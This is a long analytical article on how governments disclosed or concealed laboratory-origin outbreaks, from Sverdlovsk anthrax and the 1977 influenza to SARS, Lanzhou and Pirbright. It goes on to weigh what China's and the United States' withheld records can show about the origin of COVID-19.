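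The physicians' presentation was persuasive because it was detailed and included photographs of diseased intestines. But the detail was weaker evidence than it seemed, because their government controlled the medical records, decided which experts could travel, and would have had good reason to offer a detailed natural explanation whether or not there had been an accident. Some people in Sverdlovsk had never believed the natural explanation. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher who spent months seizing and testing meat, told reporters decades later that he and his colleagues had known it was "utter nonsense", because the timing and pattern of cases pointed to a single release into the air.

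### How the victims' whereabouts gave the laboratory away

When Meselson and his colleagues reached the city in June 1992, local doctors told them that the KGB, the secret police, had confiscated the hospital records. But the Russian government had used the KGB's papers to compile a list of 68 dead to compensate their families. The team checked the names and addresses on this list against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, an anthropologist, directed interviews with the families and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their relatives. The most important questions were where each patient had worked and where they had been in early April.

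Most patients lived or worked in the south of the city, but nine did neither. Five of those nine had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. If they caught anthrax there, it must have been during the daytime that week.

The team then mapped where each of 66 patients had probably been during working hours that week, placing pensioners and night workers at home. Sixty of these locations fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Of the other six patients, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them into the strip. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages farther out, the most distant 50 kilometres away, and all six lay along the same line.

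The wind at the city's airport blew along that line for most of 2 April. It did not do so on any other day between the start of the reservists' classes and the first recorded illness, and for the rest of April it came from that direction in fewer than 2% of reports. Because this wind was rare, the team could identify a probable date as well as a place. An infected meal at the army base might explain the reservists' illnesses, but not why pensioners at home, workers at several factories and sheep in distant villages were all on one line downwind of a laboratory.

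Two objections remained. The first was the long delay before some people fell ill, but experiments with monkeys had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and that some animals fell ill as late as about 90 days after breathing them in. The second was that far more people should have died close to Compound 19 than farther away. The team calculated that the dose at the centre of the cloud fell by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind, but that the cloud also widened and reached more people, so the dose added up across its whole width fell only fourfold.

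Meselson had seen part of this pattern in 1980, when he looked up villages named in a Soviet veterinary article and noticed that four of them lay in a straight line. He thought they might be strung along a highway. He recognised the line as the path of the wind only once he knew where the human victims had been.

The map could not show what the laboratory had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. American weapons experts thought pounds of spores must have escaped. The two estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how few spores can kill a person. Ken Alibek, a senior defector from the Soviet programme, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

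### Thirteen years to an admission

Internal Soviet papers show that officials kept to the cover story partly because they had told it for so long. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a memorandum of December 1989 that recorded a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident, and that an exchange would contradict the government's repeated statements that it had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the proposal, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

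Some officials who issued denials may not have known the truth. Hoffman concludes from a May 1990 letter to Mikhail Gorbachev that Soviet officials lied to one another, including to their president. Meselson told Statecraft that a Soviet diplomat once asked him for the map coordinates of the Sverdlovsk laboratory, because the Foreign Ministry had to declare them to the United Nations and could not get them from the Ministry of Defence.

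Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the city's 1979 anthrax outbreak, became president of Russia in 1991. In February 1992 he told President Bush privately that a military accident had caused the outbreak. In May he told a newspaper that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". When asked why he had kept quiet, he said that nobody had asked him. By then he had much less to lose by admitting the accident, since he could blame a state that no longer existed, and he wanted good relations with Washington.

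Some Russian officials continued to dispute the leak after the admission. In September 1992 a newspaper reported that the head of the committee Yeltsin had set up to oversee disarmament doubted that the infection had come from the military site. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, again denied a leak and said that his own computer analysis favoured sabotage. He argued that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax, which one release could not explain. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, later found no mixture of strains in tissue from two victims, though other victims might have differed. The bacterium was closely related to two vaccine strains and showed no sign of genetic engineering. Such a genome could come from a laboratory stock or a sick cow, so the map remains much better evidence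 of the source.

### An influenza virus that had hardly changed in 27 years

The origin of the 1977 influenza epidemic is still disputed. Chinese scientists isolated the virus, H1N1, in three places in north-eastern China in May 1977. The Soviet Union was the first to report it to WHO, in December, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*. The virus spread around the world but caused mild illness, mostly in people under about 26. Older people had been exposed to H1N1 before it disappeared in 1957.

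WHO asked influenza researchers in China and the Soviet Union whether the H1N1 virus could have come from their laboratories. They replied that their laboratories had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time, and WHO ruled out a laboratory accident on the word of the people who would have been to blame for one. Western virologists did not press the point, partly because they wanted to keep working with Soviet and Chinese colleagues during the Cold War, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. If either government had admitted an accident, it would have had to take the blame for a worldwide epidemic.

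Influenza viruses change every year through copying errors. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared the 1977 virus with strains from 1947 to 1957. Only four of the 566 amino acids in one of its main surface proteins differed from those in strains collected around 1950. The obvious explanation is that somebody had stored the virus in a freezer. Researchers noticed the resemblance as early as 1978, but most did not accept a laboratory origin until around 2009.

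If a virus reappears after many years unchanged, that is strong evidence that it had been stored, though another epidemic gives some reason for caution. Venezuelan equine encephalitis, which mosquitoes spread among horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia in 1995. The virus matched a 1963 strain that a local laboratory used in diagnostic tests, and many investigators concluded that it had escaped. Between 2000 and 2003, almost the same virus turned up again, far from any laboratory that handled it, and some of those investigators began to reconsider. Nobody has found a natural explanation for why it had changed so little.

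The main disagreement about the 1977 virus is how it got from the freezer to the public. It may have infected a laboratory worker by accident, or it may have spread from people whom researchers had deliberately infected in a vaccine trial. Soviet scientists had tested live influenza vaccines on almost 40,000 children between 1962 and 1973, and a plant in Odessa was making a live H1N1 vaccine in 1977. A small H1N1 outbreak at a US army base in 1976 had revived interest in such vaccines. Many of the 1977 samples also grew poorly at higher temperatures, a common result of weakening a virus for a vaccine. Rozo and Gronvall consider a single laboratory accident less likely because almost identical viruses appeared in three places at nearly the same time.

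C. M. Chu, a former director of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, gave the most specific testimony. He told an American colleague privately that the virus had come from trials in the Far East involving several thousand military recruits. If true, his account would nearly settle the question, but it is one man's unpublished remark, and neither government has released records that could confirm it.

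In 2026, researchers at the University of California compared the virus's mutations with those of influenza grown in cell cultures and laboratory animals. They found a similar pattern, according to UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation*. This supports a laboratory origin but does not by itself show how the virus reached people, since it could have escaped by accident or gone into a vaccine. Gronvall told the New York Times that the result was further evidence of a failed vaccine. Zimmer (2026) also quotes the disease ecologist James Lloyd-Smith, who called the result "very cool" but warned that scientists' samples usually capture only a fraction of a virus's evolution.

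The route matters in debates about current research. Critics of experiments that make viruses more dangerous cite 1977 as proof that a laboratory accident can start a pandemic. Rozo and Gronvall reply that a botched vaccine trial is weak evidence about the risks of such experiments. But if a trial did cause the epidemic, it was still an unintended result of scientific work, and whoever ran the trial had at least as much reason to hide it as a laboratory would have had to hide an accident.

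### SARS and brucellosis

After the international SARS epidemic of 2003 ended, the virus infected people in laboratories in three cities. In August 2003 a student in Singapore caught it from contaminated samples while working on West Nile virus. In December a military scientist in Taipei caught it while cleaning up a leaking waste bag without proper protection, then flew to a conference in Singapore. In spring 2004 a student at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught it and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five others.

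All three governments acknowledged these infections within weeks. They risked travel restrictions and embarrassment, and China had dismissed its health minister a year earlier for understating the original epidemic. But SARS was no longer circulating anywhere, so when a patient tested positive and had a link to a virology laboratory, there were few other plausible sources. Hospitals and health authorities also had to find everyone the patients had met. In Singapore there were 84 such people, none of whom fell ill.

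China was less forthcoming about two other infections, which became public much later than those that spread. Two more students at the Beijing institute had gone into hospital with SARS in February 2004, but neither infected anyone else. A joint report by WHO and China on the outbreak did not mention their cases. Officials confirmed the infections with antibody tests in May, and WHO acknowledged them in a report in October. Dhawan and colleagues suspect that the institute had known earlier and said nothing. This is plausible because the students had been in hospital, but the institute may have failed to recognise the disease at the time.

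Officials in Lanzhou, in north-western China, named the source of a leak long before they reported how many people it had infected. In July and August 2019 a state-owned factory that made animal vaccines used expired disinfectant on its waste gas. *Brucella* bacteria, which can cause a long, feverish illness, drifted downwind to a veterinary research institute and nearby homes. Doctors found the first infections in November and had counted 181 by December. Officials traced them to the factory and revoked its licence. Almost a year later they reported 10,528 infections among 68,571 people tested.

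The factory and its state owner faced compensation claims that would grow with every new case, which may help explain the delay. Brucellosis is also easy to mistake for other illnesses, and testing tens of thousands of people takes time. Dhawan and colleagues criticise the authorities for publishing little clinical data. Outsiders therefore know the cause of the Lanzhou accident fairly well, but they depend on the city's health commission for the number of people infected.

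### Accidents in democracies

On 10 October 1957, staff at Windscale, a site in north-west England that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons, discovered a fire in one of the reactors, which spread radioactive iodine over nearby farms. The government could not hide the fire, and within days it banned milk from roughly 500 square kilometres of countryside. A committee under the physicist William Penney finished its inquiry before the end of the month. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report and in November published a shorter account that attributed the accident partly to errors of judgement by the staff. He was seeking closer nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that the full findings would shake American confidence. The full report became public in January 1988, when the thirty-year limit on government papers ran out.

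Britain was much quicker in 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease broke out near Pirbright, where a government-funded institute and the vaccine company Merial worked with the virus. The government reported the outbreak on 3 August. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in nature, and Pirbright was the only site in the country allowed to hold live virus, so it came under suspicion almost immediately. Investigators found that a damaged drain had leaked partly treated waste into the soil, and that construction vehicles had probably carried contaminated mud towards the farms. People at the site had known about the damaged pipes before the outbreak but had not repaired them. The two organisations blamed each other, and nobody has established exactly where the virus escaped.

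In the 1950s, two US companies that made polio vaccine by the same method had similar failures, but the public heard about only one at the time. In April 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California sold batches that contained live virus, which led to 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. Children became paralysed in the injected arm, which made the cause fairly easy to recognise, and the authorities withdrew the vaccine within weeks. Vaccine from Wyeth Laboratories caused 37 cases of polio, according to Dhawan and colleagues, but the report on those cases stayed confidential. The smaller outbreak was probably easier to overlook among ordinary polio cases.

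Early in 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta accidentally mixed H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, into a sample of a much milder bird flu virus and sent it to a poultry laboratory run by the Department of Agriculture. The poultry scientists discovered the contamination in May and told the CDC laboratory. CDC's leaders, including its head, did not learn of it until 9 July, about six weeks later, and they told the public within days. Nobody fell ill. The virus had stayed inside secure laboratories, so no illness in people or farm birds would have revealed the accident if the scientists had kept quiet.

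### Secrecy, outside traces and legal exposure

| Accident | How secret the work was | What outsiders could detect | What officials risked | How long the truth took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | High | Radioactive iodine in milk | Nuclear cooperation with the US | Days for the fire, 30 years for the full report |
| Influenza, 1977 | Unclear | A worldwide epidemic with an old virus | Blame for the epidemic | No admission yet |
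| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Very high | Dozens of deaths from a disease common in local livestock | Proof of a treaty violation | 13 years |
| SARS, 2003–2004 | Mostly low | A disease no longer found elsewhere | Travel restrictions, embarrassment | Weeks, but months for two Beijing infections |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Low | Sick cattle with a 1967 strain | Trade and claims from farmers | Days for the likely site |
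| CDC influenza, 2014 | Low | Nothing outside secure laboratories | Reputation, suspended work | About seven weeks after discovery |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | Low | Infected neighbours | Compensation claims | Months for the cause, over a year for the full count |

People outside the laboratory noticed most of these accidents, but that alone did not force officials to admit them. An accident is easiest to disguise when the same disease also occurs naturally nearby. The Soviet government could blame 66 anthrax deaths on meat because anthrax was common in local livestock. Britain had no comparable explanation for a cattle virus that had been out of circulation for decades.

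Secrecy delayed disclosure in the two weapons programmes. The KGB took Soviet doctors' records, the doctors could not publish what they suspected, and Macmillan could treat Penney's findings as a matter of national security. Open laboratories can also be slow to disclose accidents. CDC staff did not tell their own director in May, although nothing about their influenza work would have prevented them from doing so.

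The effect of legal exposure is harder to separate from other influences. Governments must report foot-and-mouth disease within 24 hours of confirming it, while WHO allows 48 hours for human outbreaks and has no real penalties. But in Britain in 2007, farmers and vets were also looking for the disease, so the government would probably have had to report the outbreak quickly even under a weaker rule. In Sverdlovsk, the law seems to have made concealment more attractive. The Biological Weapons Convention banned the weapons but gave inspectors no right to visit, so a government that broke it had much to lose by confessing and little risk of being inspected.

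### Do closed governments conceal more?

The longest denial on this list is Soviet. It is reasonable to think that closed governments conceal more, because their citizens have no free press or independent courts to turn to, and doctors who talk may go to prison. But a list of known cases cannot show how much any government conceals, because it leaves out the accidents that were successfully concealed.

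Suppose a closed country and an open country each have 100 serious accidents. The closed country conceals 80, and 8 of those later come to light. The open country conceals 30, but journalists and courts expose 18 of those.

| | Closed country | Open country |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | 100 |
| Admitted at once | 20 | 70 |
| Concealed | 80 | 30 |
| Concealed but later exposed | 8 | 18 |
| Exposed concealments as a share of known accidents | 29% | 20% |

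A historian would find 18 cover-ups in the open country and only eight in the closed one, although the closed country had concealed far more accidents. Even the share of known accidents that were covered up would differ much less between the two countries than the real rates of concealment, which are 80% in the closed country and 30% in the open one.

For 2002 to 2005, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists about twenty American accidents and one Russian accident, in which a scientist died after pricking herself with a needle carrying Ebola. Russian laboratories were probably not twenty times safer, so the list likely omits Russian accidents that were never disclosed. Manheim and Lewis note that most known accidents emerged only in retrospect, often because outsiders revealed them. American law gives outsiders more ways to do that than Russian law does.

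The known record may also exaggerate the Soviet share of accidents. Western intelligence agencies watched Soviet laboratories for decades and had no similar reason to publicise accidents in allied countries. The Soviet collapse then gave investigators access to witnesses and papers they would otherwise never have seen. China's older accidents may look fewer because its government has not collapsed. The 13 years it took for the truth about Sverdlovsk to emerge are also a poor guide to how long concealment usually lasts, because nobody can count the concealments that are still going on.

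A fairer test would compare similar accidents that outsiders would probably have discovered under any government, and the SARS infections come closest. Singapore and Taiwan each disclosed the one infection they had, while China disclosed the outbreak but took months to disclose two infections that had not spread. That fits the claim, but it covers only three places, Singapore's press is not very free, and China had more infections to leave out. There is better evidence that a closed government can keep a false story going for longer. Soviet newspapers did not openly question the meat story until 1990, after censorship had loosened, although a Russian-language publication in West Germany had printed the rumours within months of the outbreak.

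People also argue in the opposite direction, treating a government's evasiveness as a sign that an outbreak came from a laboratory, as many have done with COVID-19. Dhawan and colleagues list delayed communication and official misinformation among the features that recur in seven well-known laboratory outbreaks, and present them as grounds for further investigation, not as proof. They did not check how often the same features occur in natural outbreaks, and without that comparison nobody can calculate how much more likely these features are in a laboratory outbreak than in a natural one. They may not be much more likely, since in early 2003 China also understated the original SARS epidemic, which began with infected animals.

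## COVID-19: what withheld records can and cannot show

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is where it matters most what a government's evasiveness proves. Doctors found the first known cases in December 2019 in Wuhan, a city in central China. Traders at the city's Huanan Seafood Market sold live wild animals, and scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and studied bat coronaviruses. Most virologists who work on the question think that the virus, SARS-CoV-2, reached people through the wildlife trade. The main rival view is that someone caught it through the institute's research, either in the laboratory or while collecting samples. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, or shown that the institute had a virus close enough to SARS-CoV-2 to be its ancestor. The Chinese government controls most of the records that might settle the matter.

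### What went missing in China

*The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the institute's database of 22,000 wildlife samples went offline in autumn 2019 and that outsiders have never received a copy. Shi Zhengli, the institute's leading coronavirus researcher, blamed hacking attempts, but those do not explain why the institute never gave WHO a copy on a disk. The shutdown itself is weak evidence of a leak because it probably came before anyone had caught the virus. Most accounts date it to September, and WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) cites a genetic estimate that the first human infection with the main early lineage happened around 18 November 2019, and no earlier than 23 October.

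On 3 January 2020 China's National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy their early samples. The government later confirmed the order and said it was meant to keep an unidentified pathogen out of laboratories unfit to handle it. The rule makes sense in an outbreak, but it also gave the central government control of the evidence. Doctors had taken samples from at least 100 people who fell ill in December 2019, but Anderson reports that only about 20 sequences have reached foreign researchers. WHO has also asked for 508 sequences from patients in January and February 2020 that Chinese scientists had uploaded to a national database, but has not received them.

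Officials closed the market around the new year and disinfected it. Anderson writes that they removed its animals untested, but WHO reports that samples from 457 animals in and around the market all tested negative. Both may be right, because the animals WHO lists include stray cats, rats, rabbits and hedgehogs, but not raccoon dogs or civets, which can carry this kind of virus and which traders had been selling there. Those animals were probably gone before anyone came to swab them. If so, the most useful evidence about the market, test results from those animals, was never collected, and no government can release it.

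In 2021 Jesse Bloom, an evolutionary virologist in Seattle, noticed that scientists in Wuhan had posted sequence data from early patients to an NIH archive, and that NIH had deleted them in June 2020. He recovered the files from cloud storage and reconstructed parts of 13 viral genomes. NIH said the scientists had asked for the deletion because they had updated the data and were submitting them to another database. The recovered sequences did not favour either a natural or a laboratory origin, though they suggested that the viruses from market patients did not represent all those then spreading in the city. The Wuhan scientists had already published the important mutations in a journal article, so the deletion did not conceal them.

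In March 2023, foreign researchers found genetic data from the market's January 2020 swabs in GISAID, an international database of virus sequences. They downloaded the files and found raccoon dog DNA in swabs that had tested positive for the virus, so the withheld data supported the market explanation. The files became unavailable after the researchers contacted the Chinese scientists who had posted them. GISAID said that the scientists were updating the files for a paper under review, and China's disease control centre released data with its paper in *Nature* the next month. WHO's advisers had learned of the data only from the foreign researchers, three years after the swabs were taken.

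### What WHO's two inquiries could obtain

WHO and the Chinese government agreed the terms of a joint study in July 2020, and foreign experts travelled to Wuhan early in 2021. They worked with a Chinese team, which had collected most of the data, and the two teams had to agree on the report. The foreign experts received information on 174 people who fell ill in December 2019. About 33% of those with a known history had a link to the Huanan market, 23% to another market and 45% to no market. The Chinese team had also found no earlier cases in the 76,253 medical files it searched, but its strict definition of a case would have missed mild illness.

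The foreign experts did not inspect the institute's laboratories, and its staff gave them only verbal assurances about safety. The joint report nevertheless called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign team, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. Readers therefore could not tell how much negotiation, rather than evidence, had shaped the wording. WHO then proposed a second phase that included audits of Wuhan laboratories. China's vice health minister rejected the plan in July 2021, saying it defied science.

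WHO then set up a standing group of 27 outside experts. The group met 52 times and reported in June 2025 without having seen original raw data from any source. It worked from published papers and from presentations by scientists, including Chinese scientists. It did not have the health records of laboratory staff, safety audits, details of the institute's coronavirus work, or the numbers and sources of the animals at the market. It concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that the group could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. The balance of evidence depends partly on access, because the group had evidence from market swabs but lacked the laboratory records, and so could learn more about the market.

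There was also no way to check much of the Chinese evidence. Chinese scientists reported testing 43,850 blood samples taken from 32,484 Wuhan donors before 2020 and finding no antibodies to the virus. If this result is accurate, a large hidden epidemic is unlikely. But in a city of about 11 million, roughly a thousand people could have been infected without any of them appearing in a sample of that size.

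Members of the group from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors, and another member resigned two weeks before publication. One member who signed objected to evaluating the laboratory hypothesis at all. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reports wide criticism that the findings offered nothing new, and attributes this largely to the missing Chinese data. In *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature*, 23 of the group's original members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source.

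China says it has finished its part of the search for the virus's origin. In a white paper of April 2025, the government argued that the virus had reached Wuhan on frozen goods from abroad, and proposed that investigators look at coronavirus laboratories in other countries. The frozen-goods explanation is the only one proposed that attributes the outbreak to neither a Chinese laboratory nor a Chinese market. WHO's advisers found no evidence that frozen goods had brought the virus to the market. Chinese inspectors found traces of it on only 1,455 of more than 55 million samples from frozen-food supply chains in 2020 and 2021, but their survey began too late to cover the start of the outbreak.

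### What the United States withheld

American institutions also had something to lose. NIH had paid the Wuhan institute about $600,000 over six years to study bat coronaviruses, through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. When The Intercept requested records about this research, NIH sent it 292 fully redacted pages in February 2022. In early 2020 Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that made the grant, held urgent calls with virologists about the virus's origin. According to Anderson, Fauci wrote to the head of NIH the next day, "Please delete this email after you read it". His private notes record that the scientists on the call disagreed. Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* (2026) quotes a later entry in which Fauci is almost certain of a natural origin but keeps "an open mind" about a leak.

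The most important document to emerge from the American side was a leaked funding proposal. In 2018 EcoHealth, the Wuhan institute and researchers at the University of North Carolina asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund a project called DEFUSE. It included inserting a furin cleavage site into SARS-like coronaviruses. A furin cleavage site is a short stretch of the spike protein that a human enzyme can cut, which helps the virus enter cells. SARS-CoV-2 has such a site and its closest known relatives do not. DARPA turned the proposal down as too risky. The public learned about it only in September 2021, when a group of volunteer investigators called DRASTIC posted a copy. The applicants had good reason to keep quiet whether or not anyone had done the work, since the proposal alone would have made them suspects.

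US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions:

| Assessment | Animal origin | Laboratory origin | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | FBI, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| 2023 | Four agencies and the council | FBI, moderate; Department of Energy, low | CIA and one other |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the council | FBI, Department of Energy and CIA (low) | The remaining agency |

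Low confidence means analysts regard the information behind a judgement as thin or questionable. The agencies also share much of that information, so their seven opinions are not fully independent evidence. In 2021 they all agreed that the virus was not a weapon and that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak. In 2023 they reported no direct evidence of an accident at a Wuhan laboratory, or of the virus being in one before the pandemic. China's embassy in Washington said the CIA's 2025 report had no credibility, according to Fortune (2025).

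U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning research group, sued to obtain the January 2025 assessment and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. Two agencies had changed their confidence because of new reporting, but the government blacked out their names and the reporting. The memo also mentions plans for an independent panel of outside experts, but it is unclear whether the panel ever met. ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the spy agencies, justified the deletions in its release letter on grounds such as classified information, protection of sources, internal deliberations and personal privacy. Officials could cite those grounds whatever the hidden passages said about the virus. WHO's advisers asked for the data behind the American assessments and did not get them either.

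The American government's incentives have since reversed. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June 2026 the departing director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released files under the ODNI headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, reviewed the 67 documents and found none that identified an NIH-funded virus as the source of SARS-CoV-2. Some undercut the accusation that Fauci controlled the assessments. For instance, officials considered him as an outside reviewer but rejected him because he would appear to have a conflict of interest.

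Thus officials who wanted to prove a leak, and who had authority over the classified files, published nothing that directly showed one. That is some evidence that the agencies have nothing conclusive, although officials might also withhold a decisive report to protect a source. James Erdman, a CIA officer who worked on Gabbard's review, offered another explanation in sworn testimony that Paul and Johnson (2026), two Republican senators, forwarded to the CIA. He said that the agency had withheld documents from the review and retaliated against analysts who favoured the leak hypothesis. This is one side's account, and Erdman co-founded a group critical of Fauci, according to U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*.

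The argument over the American files continues. In August 2026 a federal judge ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency to produce its documents or formally withhold them by 7 September (Taibbi 2026, *The Covid Cover-Up Suffers a Blow in Court*). In November a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed ODNI's position that it could release no more, saying that the reports remained readable after redaction (Kamb 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

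### From concealment to guilt

China's withholding of records does not prove a laboratory leak, though many people reason that it does, because an outbreak from the market would also have embarrassed the government. Traders there had sold 38 species of live animals between 2017 and 2019, including civets and raccoon dogs, which scientists had linked to the original SARS virus. WHO notes that Chinese law bans the wildlife trade in such markets. Officials who had failed to stop the trade would have had to explain why they ignored a danger known since 2003.

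The Chinese government may also be hiding records without knowing what they would show. American analysts concluded in 2021 that China's behaviour partly reflected its own uncertainty about where an investigation could lead. Fear that the institute might have leaked the virus would be enough reason for officials to withhold records. They could also know less than the laboratory's staff, as the Soviet Foreign Ministry did in the case of Sverdlovsk.

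Bayes' rule shows how much the refusal to open the laboratory's records should count as evidence. The example below uses invented numbers for three kinds of government. It assumes that a leak and a market outbreak are the only possibilities and that they start out equally likely.

| Kind of government | Chance it withholds laboratory records after a leak | Chance it withholds them after a market outbreak | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a leak, starting from 50% |
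|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds nearly everything | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| Withholds selectively | 90% | 45% | 2 | 67% |
| Usually opens its records | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |

If a normally open government had refused WHO's requests, the refusal would be strong evidence of a laboratory accident. China's refusal is weaker evidence because its government tends to withhold information about outbreaks whatever their origin. It concealed the extent of the natural SARS outbreak in early 2003. In Wuhan, police made the doctor Li Wenliang sign a confession after he warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness on 30 December 2019, before there was any public dispute about a laboratory.

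Some evidence also counts against putting China in the first row. When SARS jumped from animals to people a second time, at the end of 2003, officials in Guangdong province swabbed animals as they culled them at a market, and 14 of 18 tested positive. They then tested breeding farms in 12 provinces, and scientists published the results. Anyone who expects the same openness after a market outbreak in 2019 will find the absence of such results suspicious and should lower the 80% in the table. But the 2003 precedent may be a poor guide, because the COVID-19 pandemic did far more damage and foreign governments soon demanded that China pay for it.

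People who treat the secrecy as evidence of a leak also tend to count only the laboratory's records, although China has not released results from the farms that supplied the market either. Suppose it would withhold farm records 80% of the time after a market outbreak, but only 50% of the time after a leak, when the farms would have nothing to hide. The likelihood ratio for this second refusal is 0.6, which favours the market. Combining it with the first row of the table lowers the chance of a leak from 50% to about 43%. This calculation assumes the two refusals were separate decisions. If a single order from Beijing covered all the records, the second refusal adds no evidence. A government hiding a leak might also withhold clean farm records, since they would weaken the market explanation.

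The same test should apply to Americans who have withheld information. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Fauci invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination more than a hundred times. Rand Paul, the senator who had summoned him, had written in 2024 that he wanted to give him "a subpoena and a jail cell". Fauci's lawyers feared that prosecutors would search any answer for inconsistencies, so an innocent man would have had nearly as much reason to stay silent as a guilty one. *Open the Files* (Harrison and Sachs, 2026), which calls for an independent inquiry with the power to compel evidence, also warns against treating his silence as proof of guilt.

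### The best case for each side

The case for a laboratory origin rests on specific points rather than on secrecy in general. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, starts from DEFUSE, a 2018 proposal by the Wuhan institute's partners to put a furin cleavage site into a SARS-like virus. The next year, a SARS-like virus with such a site appeared in Wuhan. Some of the institute's researchers reportedly fell ill that autumn. The institute did its EcoHealth-funded work at biosafety level 2, the second lowest, which critics and some collaborators later called inadequate. And in six years of searching, investigators have not found an infected animal of the kind that was found quickly after SARS.

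The missing records matter because they include the Wuhan Institute of Virology's database and notebooks, the obvious way to show that it never had a close ancestor of the virus. If it never had one, releasing them would do it little harm. Withholding them would therefore be strong evidence against the institute if it could decide for itself, an inference known as the unravelling argument. But the government in Beijing decides, and it may have a reason to withhold even records that clear the laboratory, because the wildlife trade would then be the main suspected source.

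The rest of the case has gaps too. DEFUSE was never funded, and nobody has shown that the institute did the work with other money. Furin cleavage sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses. The closest known relative of SARS-CoV-2, a bat virus found in Laos, matches 96.8% of its genome, which leaves nearly a thousand differences. American analysts thought a direct ancestor would be more than 99% similar. Chan herself regards several natural explanations as plausible.

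The case for a market origin relies on where the early patients lived and what investigators found on the stalls. The homes of the earliest known patients cluster around the market, even when patients with a known link to the market are left out. Inside the market, swabs that tested positive for the virus were concentrated in the corner where vendors sold live mammals, and some contained raccoon dog DNA. Scientists also found both early lineages of the virus there. Many think the two lineages passed from animals to people separately, which would be an odd coincidence if the virus came from a laboratory. WHO's advisers describe the DNA from the stalls as the most compelling evidence of a spillover.

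In Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who mapped the early cases, estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a virus from a laboratory would first cluster at the market. That estimate depends on the list of cases. Doctors at first used a link to the market as one way of identifying patients, and WHO warns that they may have found more cases near it as a result. The map also shows something slightly different from the map of Sverdlovsk, where every patient caught anthrax from a single cloud. COVID-19 spreads between people, so an infected person from anywhere could have started a cluster in a crowded market.

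The swabs show that animals and the virus were in the same place, but infected traders could have left the virus there. In 2023, Bloom found that swabs with more raccoon dog DNA did not consistently contain more virus. The two lineages may also have diverged in people after a single infection.

More physical evidence supports the market hypothesis than the laboratory hypothesis, and none of it depends on guessing why officials kept something secret. But most of it comes from data that Chinese officials chose to collect and release. Outsiders don't have the laboratory's records, so nobody can say whether those would look as suggestive as the market data.

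### Records that would tell the difference

| Record | What would favour a laboratory origin | What would favour an animal origin |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's database, notebooks and freezer lists | A virus more than 99% identical to SARS-CoV-2, stored before the outbreak | No such virus in a complete and verifiable set |
| Health records and stored blood of laboratory staff | Antibodies in blood taken before December 2019 | No infections among staff who worked with bat viruses |
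| Trade records and stored samples from farms that supplied the market | No trace of the virus on any of them | A close ancestor in animals or farm workers before December 2019 |
| Full histories and virus sequences of the earliest patients | First cases among laboratory staff or their families | First cases among wildlife traders, with more diverse viruses along the supply route |

These records could support an origin more convincingly than they could rule it out. If the institute's freezer lists included a near-identical virus from 2018, hardly anyone would still argue for the market. If the lists included no such virus, sceptics could reply that staff had had six years to edit them. Similarly, farm records showing an infected herd would be decisive, but records showing no infection might only mean that nobody had sampled the right farm.

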